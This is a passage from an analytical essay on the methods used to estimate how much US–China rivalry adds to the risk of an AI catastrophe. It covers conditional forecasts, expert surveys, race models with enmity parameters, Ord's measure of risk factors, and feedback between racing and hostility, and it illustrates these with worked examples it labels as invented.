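| Chance of catastrophe, with or without an agreement | 2% | 10% |

Agreements are more common when progress is slow, perhaps because governments have more time to negotiate. The chance of catastrophe given an agreement is

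(0.5 × 0.6 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10%) / 0.4 = 4%.

Without an agreement it is

(0.5 × 0.4 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 10%) / 0.6 = 7.3%.

A forecaster who reasoned perfectly would therefore report a difference of 3.3 points, even though the agreement has no effect. The bias can also make a useful agreement look useless or even harmful. This could happen if governments sign only after a frightening accident, because agreements will then be most common in the worlds where AI is hardest to control.

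Asking for the pair separately under slow and rapid progress would remove the first bias, but forecasters would have to answer four questions, and other differences would remain. Another method is to ask about a close call, such as a treaty that passes or fails in the US Senate by a single vote. The two worlds would otherwise be much alike, so most of the difference in risk would come from the treaty.

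Forecasters can never check both halves of a conditional pair against what happened. Metaculus resolved the TikTok condition as "yes" and the treaty question as "no", which was consistent with the 1 percent forecast. It then annulled the other half, so neither the 5 percent forecast nor the implied effect of the condition, which was the interesting part, could be tested.

### Scores without a formula

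The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, rates US–China competition at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and describes indicators of "racing intensity". Writers can condense a lot of reading into such a score, but it is hard to use without the reasoning behind it, because many different judgements could lead to 0.75.

Suppose a rater gives two countries 0.9 for hostility, 0.8 for closeness in AI and 0.55 for the size of the prize. The average is 0.75. Scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 have the same average, but they describe two fairly friendly countries that expect a huge prize, and better diplomacy would help them less. If the rater multiplied the scores instead, reasoning that countries feel pressure to race only when all three conditions are present, the results would be 0.40 and 0.38.

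To reproduce a score, a reader needs the definition of what it rates, the date, the value of each indicator, the rule for combining them, and the meaning of each end of the scale. A score of 0.75 for two rivals that trade heavily is moderate if 1 means the most hostile relationship in the world today, but alarming if 1 means a wartime race with no precautions. A list of indicators without values and weights provides none of this information.

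An analyst also cannot use the score directly in a race model, because an enmity of 0.75 would mean accepting up to a 75 percent risk of disaster to beat a rival. A writer who gave competition 0.75 to indicate "fairly intense" probably did not mean anything so extreme.

Scoring can be better documented. For *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, researchers asked outside specialists to comment on the scoring criteria, then had experts score technologies and held discussions with them afterwards. The scores are still opinions, but a reader who disagrees with one can find the criterion behind it and change it.

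### Agreement, the pull of the scale, and accuracy

A single person's score means little if others using the same criteria give very different scores. The Delphi survey counted experts as having reached consensus on who was vulnerable to a risk, or responsible for it, when 90 percent of them were within one point of the median. With a median of 4 on a five-point scale, experts could reach "consensus" even if their ratings ranged from 3 (moderately vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable).

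When CFR asked whether the ability to build frontier AI would be concentrated or widespread in 2035, only 10 percent of respondents answered near the middle, so an average near 50 would have described almost nobody's view. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with only 32 percent of those aged 65 and over. The older group was the largest, so a younger panel would have produced a different majority.

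Experts disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in forecasts across LEAP's early questions to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. When experts disagree, the median and the average can differ greatly. If nine experts say 1 percent and one says 60, the median is 1 percent and the average is 6.9. The Delphi survey reports averages and the FRI mostly medians, which is another reason not to compare their figures directly.

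Raters can also agree on the order of cases but disagree on the level. If one rater gives three pairs of countries 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and another gives them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the scores are perfectly correlated but always 0.3 apart. Such scores could show which pair is the most hostile, but a model also needs the level. In Gan's simulation, a difference of 0.1 in enmity would move the end of an agreement by about ten months.

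The scale influences the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among categories lean towards equal shares, whatever the categories are. A Delphi expert with no idea how dangerous competition was could have put 20 percent on each of the five levels. The panel gave catastrophe a similar figure, 16.6 percent, and 18 of the 24 risks received at least 10 percent for that level. The experts may have had good reasons for these figures, but if the survey team had split "catastrophic" into two levels, the total for both might well have been higher. The team could test this by giving half the experts a different set of levels and comparing the answers.

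Stable answers offer some reassurance that forecasts are reliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale twice, nine months apart. In 74 percent of cases, their expected level moved by no more than one point. But one point was a generous margin, because most of the probability was on a few neighbouring levels. Stable answers can also be wrong, since people can repeat the same mistake.

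LEAP's record on AI progress is a reason to treat its forecasts with caution. In April and May 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours. If experts underestimate how likely rapid progress is, they may also underestimate how soon governments will feel pressure to race.

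Forecasts about governments are harder to score because the result depends heavily on definitions. LEAP's experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models, but it is probably highly relevant to an analyst studying how governments behave under pressure.

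A single outcome also does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. If China does not invade Taiwan before 2027, the Sentinel forecaster who gave 4 percent will score better than the one who gave 20, but both expected that outcome. It would take many similar questions to show whose probabilities were right. Forecasters could build such a record on questions that come up repeatedly, such as whether governments tighten chip controls or use the AI incident channel, but not on AI catastrophes.

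## Combining the numbers into one risk estimate

An analyst who has a figure for rivalry still has to connect it to the probability of a catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a way to do this in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risk of existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example by causing extinction. According to the online entry *Existential risk factor*, Ord calls anything that increases the probability of such a catastrophe an *existential risk factor* and anything that decreases it a *security factor*.

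A war between great powers is the usual example of a risk factor. It might not destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that it could push the countries involved to use weapons of mass destruction, or to spend more on developing new and more dangerous weapons.

Ord took the idea from research on global health. Health researchers count deaths from each disease, but they also ask how much less illness there would be if nobody smoked. Ord measures a risk factor in the same way:

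(chance of catastrophe at the factor's present level) − (chance of catastrophe at its lowest achievable level).

Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and thought that eliminating great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 percent. The two estimates cover different things. If a government at war released an untested AI and lost control of it, Ord's estimate would include the resulting catastrophe, but the 80,000 Hours estimate might not, because it covers only catastrophes directly due to war.

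For AI, the factor is rivalry and the catastrophe is one caused by AI. The "lowest achievable level" of rivalry is a political judgement, since no policy could make the United States and China indifferent to each other's success. Ord also allows for factors that raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another, and enmity could be one. In Gan's simulation, inspections can deter cheating at an enmity of 0.7 but not at 0.55, so comparing only the highest and lowest levels would miss some of the changes in between.

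### Adding up over levels of rivalry

Nobody knows the present level of enmity either, so an analyst has to consider several levels. The total risk is the sum, over all the levels, of

(chance of the level) × (chance of catastrophe at that level).

All the probabilities in the following example are invented. The risks are calculated with the formula for a simple race between two teams, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's. The weight of capability relative to recklessness, μ, is set to 0.5.

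| Enmity | Chance of this level | Risk if there is no agreement | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 75% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0% | 60% |

Without any agreements, the expected risk is

0.3 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 47.5%.

Putting the average enmity, 0.6, into the formula gives a risk of 58.3 percent, which is almost 11 percentage points too high. The error occurs because equal increases in enmity don't add equal amounts of risk. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 50 percentage points, while going from 0.5 to 1 adds only 25.

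Averaging can also hide a danger completely. Suppose enmity is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The formula gives no risk at 0.1 or at the average of 0.2, but it gives 16.7 percent at 0.3, so the expected risk is 8.3 percent. An analyst who averaged a panel's estimates of enmity before using the formula could make this mistake without noticing.

Now suppose the two states may reach an agreement that removes all the risk. The expected risk becomes

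0.3 × 0.9 × 75% + 0.5 × 0.7 × 50% + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0% = 37.8%.

The average chance of an agreement is 30 percent. An analyst who treated it as independent of enmity would multiply 47.5 percent by 0.7 and get 33.3 percent. That is 4.5 points too low, because states that fail to agree are more likely to be hostile. When there is no agreement, the chance that enmity is 1 is 39 percent instead of 30, and the average risk is 54 percent instead of 47.5.

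The size and direction of this error depend on how hostility affects agreements. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that coordination might become much harder if relations between major powers worsened, even without a war. That is plausible, but the 1963 test ban treaty followed one of the most dangerous crises of the Cold War. If frightened enemies were the most likely to sign agreements, an estimate that treated agreement as independent of hostility would be too high.

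An analyst who made both mistakes would multiply 58.3 percent by 0.7 and get 40.8 percent. This is only three percentage points above the correct answer, because the errors partly cancel. A plausible total is therefore poor evidence that an analyst combined the numbers properly.

The total also depends on the assumption that an agreement removes all the risk. If an agreement only halved the risk at each level, the total would be 42.6 percent.

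### How much of the risk comes from rivalry

In the same example, under Ord's measure, rivalry contributes all 47.5 points if the lowest achievable enmity is 0.25 and there are no agreements, because the risk at 0.25 is zero. If diplomacy could only lower enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk would fall to 40 percent and rivalry's contribution would be 7.5 points. An analyst who reports rivalry's contribution therefore has to specify how large a reduction in enmity counts as achievable.

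The contribution also depends on what the two teams know about each other's capability. The next table uses the same probabilities for the three levels of enmity and again leaves out agreements.

| What the teams know | Expected risk | Risk if enmity were 0.25 | Contribution of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 47.5% | 0% | 47.5 points |
| Both capabilities | 66.7% | 41.7% | 25 points |
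| Only their own | 78.6% | 73.3% | 5.2 points |

Rivalry contributes least where the total risk is highest, so a high estimate of AI risk is not in itself a reason to think that better relations between rival states would greatly reduce it.

### Counting the same danger twice

Most published estimates of AI risk already reflect some rivalry between states. Ord estimated a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, would cause an existential catastrophe in the coming century. His estimate was for the actual world, where states compete.

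Suppose an analyst starts with an overall risk estimate of 10 percent, considers hostile and friendly relations equally likely, and thinks a catastrophe is three times as likely under hostile relations. The risk must then be 15 percent under hostile relations and 5 percent under friendly ones, because these average 10 percent. If the analyst instead treated 10 percent as the risk without rivalry and added the ten-point difference, they would get 20 percent for hostile relations and count part of the effect of hostility twice.

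Double counting can also happen when war and AI are separate entries in a list of risks. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* notes that something can be both a risk and a risk factor, as climate change may be. It also shows that if a factor makes a catastrophe more likely, then learning that the catastrophe happened would raise the probability of the factor. It concludes that there may be little meaningful difference between risks and risk factors.

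The mathematics is right, but it shows only that the two things tend to occur together. Ord's measure is about what would happen if someone changed the factor, and that depends on which causes the other.

Even correctly measured contributions may not add up to the total risk. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10 percent, and a catastrophe requires both a hostile government that blocks a testing law (geopolitical rivalry) and a company that rushes out a model (commercial rivalry). Removing either would remove the whole risk, so each rivalry contributes 10 percentage points, but the total is 10, not 20.

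*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, 2026) examines whether wars involving smaller states or armed groups make great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the expected harm from terrorism and from loss of control over AI. Five conditions recur across these pathways: the quality of available information, the time leaders have to decide, how threatened great powers feel, the spread of capabilities, and the erosion of norms. A proxy war that made Washington and Beijing feel more threatened could therefore affect several estimates at once.

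An analyst who estimated each pathway separately might treat these effects as independent when they have a common cause. If a policy made great powers feel less threatened, the analyst would also undervalue it by counting its benefit on only one pathway. Kempkey considers the shared conditions the most important targets for research and intervention, but she does not compare them numerically with great-power conflict.

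### From a news index to an enmity value

Calculating the sum requires levels of enmity, but the available measurements are mostly indices of news, votes and official texts. There is no accepted rule for converting these indices into levels of enmity.

Suppose an analyst assumes that enmity is proportional to the tension index built by Rogers and colleagues, which averages 100. If an average month corresponds to an enmity of 0.3, a reading of 200 corresponds to 0.6, and the formula in the example gives a risk of 58.3 percent. If an average month corresponds to 0.1, the same reading corresponds to 0.2, and the risk is zero. The analyst can't tell from the newspapers which value for an average month is right. A proportional rule also fails at high readings. If an average month corresponds to 0.3, a reading of 400 gives an enmity of 1.2, but enmity can't exceed 1 in the race models.

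To find a better rule, researchers would have to measure accepted risk and geopolitical tension in the same periods. They could interview officials every few months about the risk of disaster they would accept to beat a rival, and compare the answers with the index. Two periods with different levels of tension would be enough to draw a straight line. Researchers would need many more to learn whether the relationship is linear, and would have to set some periods aside from the fitting to test the line's predictions.

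Interviews in Washington would calibrate the index only for American enmity. Some race models use the follower's enmity instead, so researchers would also need candid interviews in Beijing, which would be much harder to get.

The rule would also need the size of the prize as an input, because enmity can rise without any new dispute for newspapers to report. It should produce a range of enmity values with a probability for each, because a single best guess would repeat the averaging error.

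Researchers could try to avoid interviews by inferring enmity from the teams' conduct. In the simple race without information, each team's safety level is μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If two teams each chose a safety level of 0.5, their enmity could be 0.5 with a μ of 0.5, or 1 with a μ of 1. Researchers could therefore learn only the ratio of μ to enmity from conduct. They could use that ratio to predict what would happen if enmity halved, but not to determine which level of enmity corresponds to a particular index reading.

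For now, an analyst who uses an index in a race model must judge how to convert it into a model input. The most honest approach is to state that judgement and repeat the calculation with other starting points.

### When the race creates the rivalry

The sum treats enmity as existing before the race begins. But a race may increase hostility, and Rendall and colleagues describe several ways it could also make war more likely. Faster development of military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might disagree about which was stronger and both expect to win. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had broken into its computer systems. A race could also worsen tensions over Taiwan.

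Some effects could instead lower the risk. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AI could help monitor arms control agreements and that economic growth might ease tensions. They think it is very hard to predict how very advanced AI would affect international relations overall, and they don't give probabilities for these effects. Their argument supports including feedback in an estimate but not any particular size for it.

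A simple calculation shows what feedback does. Suppose hostility and racing are each scored from 0 to 100. Every 10 extra points of hostility add 5 points of racing, and every 10 extra points of racing add 4 points of hostility. If a trade dispute adds 10 points of hostility, racing rises by 5 points, which adds another 2 points of hostility, and so on. Hostility eventually rises by

10 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 12.5 points.

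The race caused 2.5 of those points. An analyst who measured hostility after all this had happened and then added something for feedback would count part of the effect twice. Measuring it on the day of the dispute and adding nothing would make the estimate too low. If the effects were stronger, hostility and racing could keep increasing each other until something outside the calculation stopped them.

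Feedback also complicates Ord's measure, which compares the present with a world in which the factor is at its lowest achievable level. If the two states kept racing, friendlier relations might not last. An estimate of what diplomacy could achieve therefore depends on whether diplomacy would also slow the race.

Analysts can avoid circular reasoning by dividing the estimate into periods. Suppose the two states have a 60 percent chance of racing over the next three years. If they race, the chance of high enmity afterwards is 50 percent, and if they don't, it is 20 percent. The overall chance of high enmity in the later period is

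0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%.

An analyst who put the chance at 30 percent today and used the same figure for every later year would miss this increase. But the method needs more inputs, and nobody has measured how much a year of racing changes the chance of high enmity.

### Rivalry in broad assessments of AI risk

Broad assessments of AI risk mostly describe rivalry without giving a number that an analyst could use in a combined risk estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats pressures on countries and companies separately, so it can help an analyst decide which effects to include, but not how large they are.

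The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from other classifications, includes "competitive dynamics" as one of its 24 categories. It lists competition beside dangers that competition can make worse, such as AI with dangerous capabilities. This suits a catalogue meant to leave nothing out, but an analyst can't add up the categories to get a total risk.

The Delphi survey used such a list. Its experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic result, and those chances alone add up to at least 180 percent. The individual estimates could still all be right, because one catastrophe can belong to several categories.

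*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* goes further by setting out a sequence of causes. It covers six catastrophic risks, including geopolitical risk, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The danger in its geopolitical pathway is an international environment so unstable that almost any event could start a war. The paper classifies this risk as *second-order*, meaning an unintended consequence of an earlier effect, and as *non-linear*, because small events can interact and escalate.

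The historical comparison is the Cold War, when ideological rivalry made wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense. If almost any event can start a war, listing possible triggers won't produce a probability. An analyst would do better to estimate how often crises occur and how likely each one is to escalate, then ask how an AI race changes both.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* doesn't assign probabilities, and it acknowledges that its six risks can overlap. In one of its examples, an AI race leads an authoritarian government to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on a system of autonomous weapons, which would count as both a geopolitical risk and a cyberattack. A full estimate would need to include both this pathway, from racing to war, and the one that most race models cover, in which hostility makes AI itself less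 safe.

### Whether rivalry should have a number at all

Given these difficulties, an analyst could treat rivalry as a scenario without assigning it a probability. The analyst would describe one world in which the United States and China are hostile and closely matched and another in which they cooperate, then look for policies that work in both.

*A critique of The Precipice* gives reasons to be cautious about Ord's probabilities, and these reasons also apply to estimates involving rivalry. Existential catastrophes have no precedent, so forecasters have only indirect data and almost no feedback on the accuracy of their estimates. The critique adds that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and that specialists often predict political events less accurately than simple rules do. It warns that unreliable numbers could create false confidence and lead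 to worse decisions. It proposes instead putting more effort into helping humanity survive and recover from whatever happens.

Its four writers disagreed about whether unreliable probabilities are better than none. Their caution makes the most sense for a single headline figure, because someone who reads that rivalry adds 12.4 points to AI risk will probably assume the calculation is more reliable than it is.

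The usual reply is that estimates can be useful without being precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers show only the right order of magnitude. That is enough to compare causes whose risks differ enormously, as those from asteroids and AI do in his book. It is less helpful for rivalry, whose contribution in the invented example ranges from about 5 to 48 points depending on what the teams know.

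People who refuse to give a probability still have to choose policies, and those choices imply a probability. A government that spends heavily on preparing for a hostile race and very little on an agreement is acting as if agreement were unlikely or not worth much. If it writes down its estimates, other people can see which assumptions they disagree with.

Writing down numbers can also show which decisions depend on the unknown quantities. Suppose that better inspection technology would raise the chance of an agreement by 10 percentage points at every level of enmity in the example, and that an agreement would still remove all the risk. The technology would reduce the total risk by 4.8 points if the teams knew neither capability, 6.7 if they knew both and 7.9 if each knew only its own. Lowering enmity to 0.25 without any agreement would reduce it by 47.5, 25 and 5.2 points respectively. The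 case for improving relations therefore depends much more on what the teams know than the case for inspections does, which would be hard to see from a description of the scenarios alone.

An analyst can also give the risk at each level of rivalry and let readers assign their own probability to each level. In the example, a reader who was certain that enmity is 1 would use a risk of 75 percent, or 67.5 percent after allowing for a possible agreement. The analyst then doesn't have to claim to know how hostile the two governments are, but the risk at each level still depends on a model that nobody has tested on an AI catastrophe.

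The estimate needs a date, whichever form an analyst chooses. *The Precipice* described a great-power war within the decade as almost unthinkable. Almost four years later, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war, and that racing between AI companies had increased.

Ord also separates changes in a danger from changes in what people know about it. Countries reduced the danger from climate change by cutting their expected emissions. Scientists lowered the estimated danger, without changing the climate, by narrowing the range of likely warming. An estimate of enmity between Washington and Beijing could similarly rise because they had quarrelled, or because new interviews showed that officials had been more hostile all along. Relations would have worsened only in the first case, so an analyst who revises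 the estimate should say why it changed.
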